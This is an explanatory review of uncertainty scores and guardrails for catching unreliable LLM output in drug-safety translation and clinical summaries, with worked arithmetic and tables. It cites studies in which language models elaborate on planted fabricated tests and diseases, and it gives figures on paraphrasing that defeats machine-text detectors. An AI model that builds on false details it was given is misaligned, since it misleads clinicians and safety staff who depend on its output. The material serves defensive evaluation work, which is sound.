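# Document-level and token-level uncertainty scores for catching unreliable LLM text in high-stakes work

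## How uncertainty scores fit into the checking of high-stakes text

Uncertainty quantification means computing a number that expresses how unsure a large language model is about an input or its own output. Such models now draft discharge summaries, turn recorded consultations into clinical notes and translate safety reports. Somebody usually has to check the result. At the Dutch university hospital described in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians must review and edit each summary that the record system's built-in model drafts. Checking takes time, and errors are hard to spot in fluent text. Uncertainty scores, which can apply to a whole document or to single words, offer a way to direct the reader's attention.

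The question is pressing in drug safety, or pharmacovigilance, where staff track the harm that medicines do once patients are taking them and most of the evidence is free text. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 empirical studies and concluded that the evidence supports supervised use for tasks such as extraction and triage, but not autonomous decisions. In an early attempt to build supervision into the software, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), from the drug company GSK and Harvard University, fine-tuned a model to translate Japanese safety reports into English. As they describe in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, they added three safeguards: a score for the incoming document, a dictionary comparison of drug names and medical terms, and a score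 for each word of the translation.

### What the model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. In translation, the model also conditions on the source document at every step. The simplest decoding rule always picks the most probable token. Others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or trade probability against repetition, as the rule in the GSK and Harvard system did.

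The probabilities exist before the choice, and software can record them. Suppose a model has written "The patient received 50" and now puts 98% of its probability on "mg" and 2% on "mL". It has almost settled the matter. Suppose that a few words later it spreads its probability evenly over the opening tokens of four drug names. Token entropy puts a number on that spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

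The entropy sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first case has an entropy of 0.14 bits and the second has 2 bits; a model that put all its probability on one token would score zero. Some commercial models do not expose their probabilities. For these, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running the finished text through a separate open model and computing the entropy there. The result is a proxy, since it reflects the open model's uncertainty about the commercial model's words.

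The other input to these scores is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. Models compute an embedding for each token in a text, and a longer text is usually given a single embedding by averaging those of its tokens, position by position. Hakim and colleagues did this for whole safety reports. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) still uses the method to represent each sentence of a hospital record. Because the averaged lists are of equal length, a program can compute the distance between two documents as the square root of the summed squared differences between their embeddings. A new document that lies far from every known safety report may not be a safety report, and a program can flag it before the model begins translating.

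### Being unsure and being wrong

Neither score measures truth. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce nonsense with low entropy, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. A translation model that has learned the wrong English name for a Japanese product will produce that name with near certainty every time, so no entropy threshold will catch the error.

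Entropy can also be high where the text is correct. A Japanese phrase may translate equally well as "recovered", "got better" or "the symptoms resolved". A good model divides its probability among the three, so entropy rises even though any of them would be right. One remedy is to generate several outputs, group those that mean the same thing and measure how far the groups disagree, which is called semantic entropy. This removes much of the noise from synonyms but requires several generations per document. It still would not catch the wrongly learned drug name. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that any method that looks for disagreement can miss errors a model makes consistently.

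An uncertainty score is useful only to the extent that the model is more uncertain where it makes errors, and this has to be tested for each task. When Hakim and colleagues averaged token entropy over each translated case, the average tended to be higher in the cases that reviewers judged clinically accurate, the opposite of how a warning signal should behave. *LoRU* (2026), which proposes a newer uncertainty-based detector, cautions in its ethics statement that such detection cannot guarantee that an answer is correct.

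*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* repeats a common distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions the model received. Faithfulness errors are the main concern in translation and summarisation. If an English narrative states that the patient recovered but the Japanese report doesn't mention recovery, the statement is unsupported text, even if the patient did recover. However, a perfectly faithful translation would also reproduce any errors in its source. In the GSK sample, reviewers found contradictions in 30 of 210 source reports.

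### Where a score can attach

The earliest use of an uncertainty score is to check whether the incoming document belongs in the workflow. If it doesn't, it can be rejected or sent to a person. Non-genuine inputs include fabricated reports, encyclopedia articles and letters in the wrong language. It helps to score the document before generation because a model will often turn such an input into a tidy narrative that looks like all the others.

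Once the model has finished, a score for the whole output can help decide whether anyone should use the text without reading it in full. A simple version averages the entropy of all the tokens. Averaging is weak for safety work because it can hide a single uncertain word. In a narrative of 300 tokens, one drug name whose entropy jumps from 0.3 to 3 bits raises the average by less than 0.01 bits, even though that name may be the only thing wrong with the document.

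A score for each token or span shows where the uncertainty lies. Software can shade the uncertain words so that reviewers see where to look first, and leave the decision to them. But it cannot shade missing words, and omissions are common. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 statements that the record did not support. They explain that omissions are harder to find than invented statements, which can be checked against the record. An omission leaves no claim to check, so a detector must first work out which facts in the record belonged in the summary. Entropy is computed over the words in the output, not the facts in the record, so it is poorly suited to finding omissions.

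### Hard checks and soft checks

Hakim and colleagues divide their safeguards, which they call semantic guardrails, into hard and soft. A hard check applies a rule and gives a yes or no. Their hard check uses GSK's in-house drug dictionary to look up every drug name in the source and the translation, and flags any name that appears in only one of them. The dictionary links brand names to generic names, so a legitimate switch between them need not count as a mismatch. A soft check gives a score, and somebody must choose a threshold or look at the case. Both uncertainty scores in the system are soft checks.

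Whether to use a rule or an uncertainty score depends on how serious the error is. Patient-safety bodies in the United States and Britain use "never event" for incidents that proper precautions should prevent entirely, such as giving a patient a drug that the record warns against. Hakim and colleagues put an invented drug name in a safety report in the same class. A rule suits an error that must never happen better than a probabilistic warning does. In a random sample of 20 cases, their rule caught every drug name that the model had invented.

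A hard check gives a definite yes or no, but the answer can still be wrong if the rule is flawed. This one matched exact spellings, so a slightly misspelled drug name could slip past the dictionary on one side of the comparison. It also raised false alarms, leaving many names of adverse events unmatched even in human translations, because those names overlap with ordinary words. The potential for error is easier to see in a soft check, because it depends on the threshold. A low threshold flags nearly everything and saves the reviewer no time, while a high one misses errors.

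Thresholds also transfer poorly between settings. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* calibrated its entropy thresholds on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and warns that they will not carry over to settings with a different ratio. Anyone who adopts such a score has to recalibrate the threshold on their own documents.

### Grading a soft check

At a given threshold, recall is the share of bad items that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Low recall lets errors through, which reviewers usually notice much later. Low precision means reviewers spend time on text that was fine.

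Some measures of how well a score catches bad text depend on the chosen threshold, so researchers also report measures that cover all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The input-distance score in the GSK and Harvard system reached 0.80, so a non-genuine document scored higher than a genuine one about four times in five.

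AUROC does not depend on how many items are bad, which misleads people when errors are rare. Suppose a crude check flags 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and we run it on three batches of 1,000 sentences that differ only in how many are unsupported.

| Unsupported sentences in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
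| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The check and its AUROC are the same in every row. In the first batch, flags are nearly reliable enough for a reviewer to accept without checking. In the last, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, and a busy reviewer would soon learn to ignore them.

The final column gives AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It falls as errors become rarer, so it reflects the reviewer's experience more closely. However, it has no fixed baseline. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of bad items, so 0.25 is five times better than chance in the middle row but worse than chance in the top row. An AUPRC is therefore close to meaningless without the error rate, and AUPRCs from data with different error rates are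 not comparable. Lin and colleagues report both measures for their ranking of sentences in hospital records. In that data, 37% of the sentences counted as positive, so guessing would have given an AUPRC of about 0.37.

The middle row is close to real conditions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the open model Llama-3.3-70B summarise five kinds of medical and biomedical text, and used GPT-5 to label each summary sentence as supported by the source or not. Between 4.4% and 8.5% of sentences were unsupported, depending on the kind of text. Their system gives each sentence a support score from a second model and sets the threshold for flagging using labelled examples. On hospital-course summaries, where 6.1% of sentences were unsupported, it flagged 13.5% of all sentences and caught 86% of the unsupported ones. These figures imply that roughly four in ten flags were correct. This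 is useful to a reviewer, who can find most of the errors by looking closely at about a seventh of the text. However, about one in seven unsupported sentences is not flagged.

### The GSK and Harvard translation system

An individual case safety report is the standard record sent to drug companies and regulators when someone suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient. GSK's database requires a valid report to include an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected adverse reaction and at least one suspected GSK product. Drug safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. Kim and colleagues define an event as anything untoward that happens around the time a patient uses a medicine, and a reaction as harm for which a causal link is at least reasonably suspected. Safety staff judge that link from the reports, so a translation that adds or drops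 liver failure changes the evidence they use.

GSK paid for the study, and most of its authors work there. The company gave Harvard access to a database of more than four million cases collected over two decades. The team assembled 131,037 training examples from these cases, each pairing the original text of a report with an English narrative produced by an outside contractor. Japanese accounted for 58,855 of the examples, German for 30,370, French for 28,548 and Spanish for 13,264. The researchers added 10,000 general translation pairs per language from a public collection. Many reports have structured fields (the patient's age and sex, the country, the seriousness of the event, the product) as well as prose, so the team wrote the fields out as text and placed them before the narrative. The model therefore had to turn form fields into sentences as well as translate.

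The team compared three models that could run on its own secure server, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer. It measured their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the tokens of a correct translation; lower is better, and 1 is perfect. None of the three was usable before fine-tuning. Afterwards, mt5-xl, a multilingual model that Google researchers had described in 2021, reached 1.43, compared with 113 for mpt-7b-instruct and 131 for a Japanese version of StableLM. This means mt5-xl typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 70%, while the other two gave it less than 1%. The comparison is rough because the models split text into tokens differently, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

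Standard translation metrics gave less clear results. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference translation, was a respectable 0.39. Its word error rate was 0.73, meaning an editor would have to make word changes equal to 73% of the reference's length to turn the output into the reference. It is hard to see why Hakim and colleagues also count this as a sign of good quality. However, such metrics penalize harmless rewording, so the expert review is better evidence.

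That review covered 210 Japanese cases in two phases. The researchers divided the sample evenly among vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs, and gave priority to serious cases. In the first phase, safety experts fluent in both languages checked and corrected the contractor's existing English versions to create a reliable baseline. They found that only 29 of the 210 had no added or missing information. The model had been trained on contractor narratives of this kind, which may explain some of its tendency to add and drop facts.

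In the second phase, two experts independently compared each machine translation with the baseline, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They marked an error category if it occurred even once in a case. Several of the resulting rates differ between the preprint's tables and its text.

| Finding in the machine translation | Cases out of 210 | Share in the preprint's table | Share in its running text |
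|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 | 71% | 66% |
| Wrong dates or times | 135 | 64% | 60% |
| Nonsensical phrases | 135 | 64% | 62% |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 | 60% | 59% |
| Contradictions | 86 | 41% | none given |
| Wrong dosage | 34 | 16% | none given |
| Clinically accurate overall | 73 | 35% | none given |

These gaps are small, but the share of machine translations with a perfect score for clarity differs more, at 45% in the running text and 15% in the table. The tables are safer to rely on because their counts add up to 210. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

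The translator did poorly on both measures. Only about a third of its outputs were clinically accurate, and on a separate five-point scale the reviewers rated just 19 of the 210 as entirely correct. This is partly because one wrong date in a long narrative was enough to mark the whole case as containing an error. The sample also emphasized serious cases, which may have made it harder than routine work. An earlier pilot on 20 translations had much better results, with 16 acceptable overall and only 2 containing a drug error. Most importantly, mt5-xl is a small, old model, so its error rates can't be used to estimate what a translator built in 2026 would get wrong. They do show that the three safeguards were applied to text with many errors.

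Current systems do better, though how much better depends on who judges them. In the closest recent counterpart, *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists rated English translations that DeepL, a commercial translation service, produced from 310 German radiology reports. Of their 520 ratings, 65.2% were good or excellent and 11.2% were poor or unusable. Some mistakes would matter a great deal to a patient, such as translating "Mehrsklerosierung", a term for increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis". The radiologists barely agreed on the scores but agreed well on which words to change.

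In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and use a language model to draft the record from scratch. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. When they varied the standard of proof on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, so a rate of this sort means little without the method used to produce it.

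Mehri and colleagues reported a far less worrying result. Pairs of clinicians read 292 discharge summaries written by GPT-4o, and both clinicians rejected only 9 (3.1%). None reported any invented content. However, they did not have the patients' full records, so they could notice a medically implausible statement but not a plausible one that the record did not support.

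## Scoring the incoming document

Some outputs are unreliable because the input was unsuitable. Drug companies receive large volumes of safety reports from many partners, and these can include a misdirected letter or an invented case. Hakim and colleagues try to catch such documents by computing an input-distance score before translation.

### Distance from known reports

The translation model, mt5-xl, has an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the translation. The score uses only the encoder. A program averages the encoder's token embeddings into a single embedding for the new document, then measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from that embedding to each of the stored embeddings it computed the same way from the training reports.

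The score is the distance from the incoming document to the nearest stored report. Hakim and colleagues describe it as a k-nearest-neighbours distance, so it can also use several of the closest reports.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a new document has three tokens with embeddings (1, 4), (3, 2) and (5, 3). Their average is (3, 3). A second new document has an average of (7, 6). The store holds three genuine reports.

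| New document | Distance to report at (2, 3) | Distance to report at (3, 5) | Distance to report at (4, 4) | Score | Result with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | Passes |
| (7, 6) | 5.83 | 4.12 | 3.61 | 3.61 | Flagged |

Averaging the distances to all three reports would give 1.47 and 4.52 and lead to the same decisions. Using several neighbours makes the score less sensitive to a single stray document in the store. If the store accidentally included an encyclopedia article, for example, a single-neighbour score would accept similar articles.

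People usually choose the threshold by scoring genuine reports that are not in the store. If 95% of those score below 2, a threshold of 2 will flag about one genuine report in twenty. Medical researchers describe the trade-off between missed documents and false alarms using sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of genuine documents that the check passes). The system can discard a flagged document automatically or send it to a person.

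The score does not replace the legal and administrative test of what counts as a report. A real account of a side effect that does not identify the patient would probably lie close to the stored reports but would not meet GSK's four criteria.

### The test on planted documents

Hakim and colleagues tested the score on 80 genuine texts sampled from their training and validation sets and 25 texts that did not belong: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, 7 fake Japanese case reports in a format similar to the real ones, 2 Japanese texts unrelated to drug safety and 2 texts in other languages. The 25 planted texts were typically further from the stored reports than the genuine ones, and the score separated them from the validation texts with an AUROC of 0.80.

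The comparison with validation texts is the fair one, because the store came from the training data and a training text would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, unless the program excluded it. The paper does not state how many of the 80 were validation texts. If there were 40, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92, which runs from a weak score to a very good one. More validation texts would hardly have narrowed the interval, because there were only 25 planted documents, and that is the main limit on precision.

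Hakim and colleagues also write that the score could tell the two groups apart with three counterexamples, which suggests better separation than the AUROC of 0.80. If a threshold had misplaced only three planted texts, the other 22 would have outranked every genuine text, and the AUROC would have been at least 0.88. Three misplaced genuine texts could lower it to 0.80 only if there were about 15 validation texts or fewer. Either the validation sample was small or more than three documents overlapped.

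The result also depends on the mix of planted texts, because Wikipedia articles and foreign-language texts should be easier to spot than fake reports in the right format. A score that separated the 18 easier texts perfectly and did no better than guessing on the seven fakes would have reached an AUROC of 0.86. The actual result was lower, so the score either missed some of the easy texts or tended to place the fakes closer to the stored reports than it placed real reports. The published AUROC pools all 25 texts, so it can't show which happened, and seven fakes would be too few to tell even if they were scored separately. The test also lacked the documents most likely to reach a drug company by mistake, such as a complaint about a broken inhaler or a doctor's question about dosage.

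### When non-genuine documents are rare

Nearly a quarter of the test documents were planted. The proportion is likely to be far smaller at a working intake desk, so precision will be lower. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming documents are non-genuine, and the check has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-genuine documents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine reports | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

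Only 80 of the 2,060 flags are correct, or about one in 26. If the system discarded flagged documents automatically, it would throw away 1,980 genuine safety reports to remove 80 documents that did not belong. A company that must collect and assess such reports could not accept this.

The example is also optimistic, because an AUROC of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of decisions are correct. If the distances in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a score with that AUROC would have a sensitivity and specificity of about 72% at the threshold where the two are equal, and would raise about 2,700 false alarms. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of genuine reports would still raise 99 false alarms and would catch only about 13 of the 100 non-genuine documents.

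Sending flagged documents to a person is more defensible. In the table, the flagged fifth of the documents contains four-fifths of the non-genuine ones, so a clerk who would open every document anyway could start there. But if nobody would otherwise have read the flagged documents, someone must read 2,060 extra documents to find 80 non-genuine ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.8%.

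### Other ways to recognise an unusual input

It might seem simpler to let the model translate the document and see whether it struggles. A program can do this by computing perplexity, the measure that separated the three fine-tuned models, on the model's own output. For an output of T tokens y₁ to y_T, produced from a source x, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x))

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity rises on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model to summarise BBC news and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity tended to be lower on the unfamiliar articles, and its AUROC for recognising them was 0.42, worse than guessing. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model can write a stock sentence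 like this with high confidence, even if it is unrelated to the article, because the words are easy to predict once the sentence has begun.

Ren and colleagues got better results from embeddings. They averaged the encoder's token embeddings, as the GSK and Harvard team later did, but they did not search for the nearest stored document. They fitted a single bell-shaped cloud to all the familiar documents and measured the Mahalanobis distance to its centre:

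MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new document's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the familiar documents, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The formula gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where familiar documents vary little. Suppose the familiar embeddings are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Documents at (9, 0) and (0, 3) then have the same Mahalanobis distance, because 81/9 and 9/1 both equal 9, although the first is three times as far from the centre in ordinary distance.

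Some directions vary widely in text of every kind, so being unusual along them reveals little about whether a document belongs. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a background cloud, MD₀, fitted to a broad sample of web text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

If the background cloud has the same centre and a variance of 9 in both directions, the document at (9, 0) scores 9 − 9 = 0 and the one at (0, 3) scores 9 − 1 = 8. After the correction, only the second document has a positive score, because it departs from a pattern specific to the familiar texts. A negative score suggests that a document fits the familiar texts better than it fits text in general.

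Ren and colleagues trained an English–French translation model on a standard public collection and tested it on text from other fields. They also tried a logistic regression classifier trained to separate the embeddings of familiar documents from those of general web text. The figures below are AUROCs for recognising each kind of text as unfamiliar.

| Score | Medical | Legal | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
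|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the translation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Classifier on the input embedding | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Perplexity ranked medical text as more familiar than text from the model's own field about two times in three. The relative distance worked well on medical text but, like every other score, failed on legal text. Ren and colleagues found that the legal set shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and suggest this as a reason for the failure. An input score measures how closely a document resembles the reference documents, and a document can resemble them without being what the workflow expects.

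In their summarisation tests, the wrong documents were harder to detect when they resembled BBC news. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on online stories and dialogues, which are very unlike BBC news, but only 0.65 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. On those articles, the relative distance reached 0.83 and the classifier 0.997. In drug safety, a Wikipedia article corresponds to the dialogues, and a fake case report to the CNN and Daily Mail articles. A company with enough examples of the wrong documents it receives might therefore do better with a trained classifier than with any distance.

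A single cloud also fits poorly when the embeddings form several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) shows they often do in text generation. If half of a company's genuine reports are short vaccine forms and half are long hospital letters, in two clusters far apart, the centre of the fitted cloud falls in the empty space between them. A document that resembles neither kind could then receive a Mahalanobis distance near zero. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this error because the document's nearest stored report is still far away. However, that method has to keep and search the stored reports, while a Mahalanobis distance needs only an average and a covariance matrix.

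### Fabricated reports that look right

A fabricated report may have the right format, vocabulary and language, in which case its embedding should be close to those of genuine reports. Language models have made such reports easy to produce, which has drawn attention to a different kind of check that estimates whether a machine wrote the document.

People are poor at telling machine-written text from human writing. For *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) collected 4,212 medical reports in English and French. One language model extracted the clinical facts from each report, and another wrote a new report from those facts. Nine medical experts then judged 100 reports each, half written by people and half by Microsoft's open model Phi-4. Four of the experts were certified physicians; the paper describes the other five as residents in one place and as students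 in another. The nine experts were correct 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. A classifier that the researchers trained on the same kind of data was correct 98% of the time.

The 98% accuracy may not hold for other models. All the machine-written reports used to train and test the classifier came from Phi-4 and the same collection, and the classifier relied partly on small differences in word frequency that another model may not share. Half the test reports were machine-written. If only 1% of 10,000 incoming reports were machine-written and the classifier got 2% of each kind wrong, it would correctly flag 98 machine-written reports and wrongly flag 198 human-written ones.

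The experts in this task were guessing who wrote the text, not looking for mistakes. A reviewer who cannot tell that a machine wrote a discharge letter may still notice that it gives the wrong dose. The human result therefore does not establish Rouhizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors.

### Detectors based on word probabilities

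A detector that needs no training examples would avoid the dependence on one generator. Most such detectors run the suspicious text through a language model and look at the probabilities of its words. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, set out the formula of a well-known one, Fast-DetectGPT. In simplified form it is

S = (log-probability of the actual text − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

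The expected value is the average the model would get if it chose each token itself, given the words before it. Language models tend to choose more probable words than people do, so a high S suggests a machine author.

Specialised writing weakens this signal. *DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AUROC of a probability-based detector rises with the gap between human writing and the generating model's text, minus the gap between the detector's own model and that same text. In medicine and law, machine text may closely resemble expert human writing, while a general-purpose detector assigns low probability to both. This shrinks the difference between the gaps and makes the detector less able to tell human and machine text apart.

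DivScore addresses this with two versions of an open model, Mistral-7B. One is the general version. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the other on answers that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, gave to about 22,000 medical and 24,000 legal questions. The score is a ratio:

DivScore = average entropy of the adapted model / average cross-entropy between the two models

Cross-entropy is high when the two models assign different probabilities. Machine-written specialist text tends to be predictable to the adapted model and to produce a high cross-entropy, so it gets a low score. Machine-written hospital notes averaged an entropy of 0.46 and a cross-entropy of 3.56, for a score of 0.13. Human-written notes averaged 0.88 and 2.80, for a score of 0.31.

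The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of human and machine texts from each of four collections, with machine versions from four models. The AUROC was above 0.98 in every combination. They also measured recall at a threshold that allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 human texts, which is closer to what an intake desk needs. This revealed differences that were not visible in the AUROC. On Australian legislation and court documents rewritten by OpenAI's o3-mini, the AUROC was 0.99 but recall was only 43%.

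Disguising the text hurt detection more. The table shows recall at the same strict threshold for GPT-4o text before and after an automatic tool paraphrased it or swapped individual words.

| Text | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Words substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 96% | 13% | 43% |
| Answers about biomedical research | 86% | 29% | 23% |
| Australian legislation and court documents | 70% | 3% | 11% |
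| Legal questions and answers | 88% | 6% | 12% |

Chen and colleagues describe DivScore as robust because it usually held up better than competing methods. But it would still miss seven out of eight fake hospital notes that a forger had run through a paraphrasing tool, so it is better suited to catching people who aren't trying to evade detection.

A test from autumn 2026 raises doubts about this family of detectors. In earlier evaluations, the model often continued the opening of a human text, whereas real users give instructions. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, generated text from instructions with five recent models and found that leading detectors became much weaker. Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.59 across seven collections, and Binoculars, which compares two models, averaged 0.60. Averaging the token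 entropy did better, at 0.81.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure of the two-model detectors to cross-entropy, which fell on instructed text and pushed its scores towards the human range. Their method uses one model and measures how sharply entropy jumps from token to token. It adds up the heights of the local peaks, then divides by the length of the text and by its average entropy. Entropy tends to be steadier in human writing, while machine text alternates between predictable stretches and sudden points where the next token is hard to predict. The method raised the average AUROC to 0.87.

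The new method did not solve the problem for medicine, scoring only 0.56 on PubMedQA, a collection of questions and answers about biomedical research papers. Plain entropy scored 0.70, and the other earlier detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues explain that human text dense in technical terms has jumps in entropy like those of machine text, and warn that false alarms may be more common on technical writing. They did not test DivScore, which had done almost perfectly on PubMedQA but whose formula also depends on cross-entropy. Neither study shows how well DivScore would work on their instructed text.

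Zhou and colleagues built a detector that lets the user limit the share of human texts it wrongly flags. They trained it on human and machine texts from eight fields, including medicine and legislation, and kept only human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to avoid mistaking machine text for human text. The default limit is 5%, which would still allow up to 495 false alarms among 9,900 human-written reports. Like other thresholds, the limit may not hold for a company's own documents.

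### Unusual, machine-written and false

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not detect lies. The machine-written reports in the Geneva experiment by Rouhizadeh and colleagues were based on the facts of real cases, so many were presumably accurate. More honest reports will be written with AI as doctors use AI scribes and patients ask chatbots to help them describe side effects. A rule that rejected machine-written reports would lose the evidence in them. It might also be unfair to honest people who write in English as a second language, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors were biased against them.

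People can also fabricate reports without a machine, for example by copying a real report and changing the name of the drug. The input-distance score would correctly place the fake close to known reports, and an authorship detector would correctly classify it as human writing, but neither would show that the report is false.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a genuine report, may be more harmful. Drug safety depends on noticing reactions that nobody has reported before, and the first report of one may lie far from everything in the store. So may reports about a newly launched product or from a clinic with an unusual writing style. Hakim and colleagues built their store from past cases, so novelty alone can raise the score. Regularly adding new genuine reports would help with new products and formats, but not with the first report of a new reaction. This is a strong reason to have a person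 look at distant documents before anyone discards them.

### False details in an otherwise normal document

A document can also be genuine except for a single false statement. An input-distance score is very hard to use for detecting this, because it averages the embeddings of all the tokens. In a 500-token report, the five-token name of an invented laboratory test contributes 1% of the average. It may also slightly alter the embeddings of nearby words, but the average will hardly change.

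Language models often accept such details. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one fabricated test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. The news story *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* lists some of the inventions, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". One model described "Helkand Disease", which does not exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes poor absorption of food and diarrhoea.

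The six models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Omar and colleagues then tried a prompt designed to reduce these errors, which lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, made no significant difference. The prompt is easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but GPT-4o, the best of the six, still elaborated on 23% of the fabrications, down from 53%.

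These models are now old, but *New model old risks sociodemographic bias and adversarial hallucinations vulnerability* repeated the experiment with GPT-5, which also adopted or elaborated on planted details. A team that again included Omar and Sorin published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, it tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. The prompts came from hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts.

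Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that realistic discharge notes fooled the models tested more often than social media did. This is a problem for document intake because an input-distance score passes documents that resemble genuine clinical text, and that resemblance seems to make a model more willing to accept what they contain. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* adds that larger models tended to be less susceptible, though with exceptions, and that appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept false claims.

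The experiments do not apply directly to translation. A clinical assistant should question a test that does not exist, but a translator should keep its name unchanged in the English, because the safety team needs to know what the reporter wrote. The model might add an explanation of the test or replace its name with a real test's name. Either would put unsupported text into the record and make the original oddity harder to notice. Checking names against a list of real laboratory tests would catch "serum neurostatin", but not an invented result for a real test.

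## Scoring the whole output

A genuine safety report can pass the intake check and still be translated poorly, so the finished text needs its own score. That score can come from token probabilities, comparing several versions of the text, or asking the model how confident it is.

### Sequence probability

The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. For L tokens y₁ to y_L, written from a source x, it is

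P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁ … y_L₋₁, x)

The simplest score in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is 1 − P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the product of the output's token probabilities. It suits short answers but penalises long ones, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 30-token sentence has a probability of 0.74 and a 300-token narrative 0.05, even though the model was equally sure of every token.

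Perplexity, which the intake tests also used, removes this direct effect of length by averaging over the tokens. It ranks documents by uncertainty in the same order as the average log-probability does.

As with average token entropy, one uncertain word barely changes the score. In a hypothetical example, three discharge notes are each 400 tokens long. Notes A and C are correct. Note B is the same as A except that it gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the model gave that dose token a probability of only 0.10.

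| Note | Probability of each ordinary token | Probability of the dose token | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.053 | 0.95 |
| B, wrong dose | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.059 | 0.10 |
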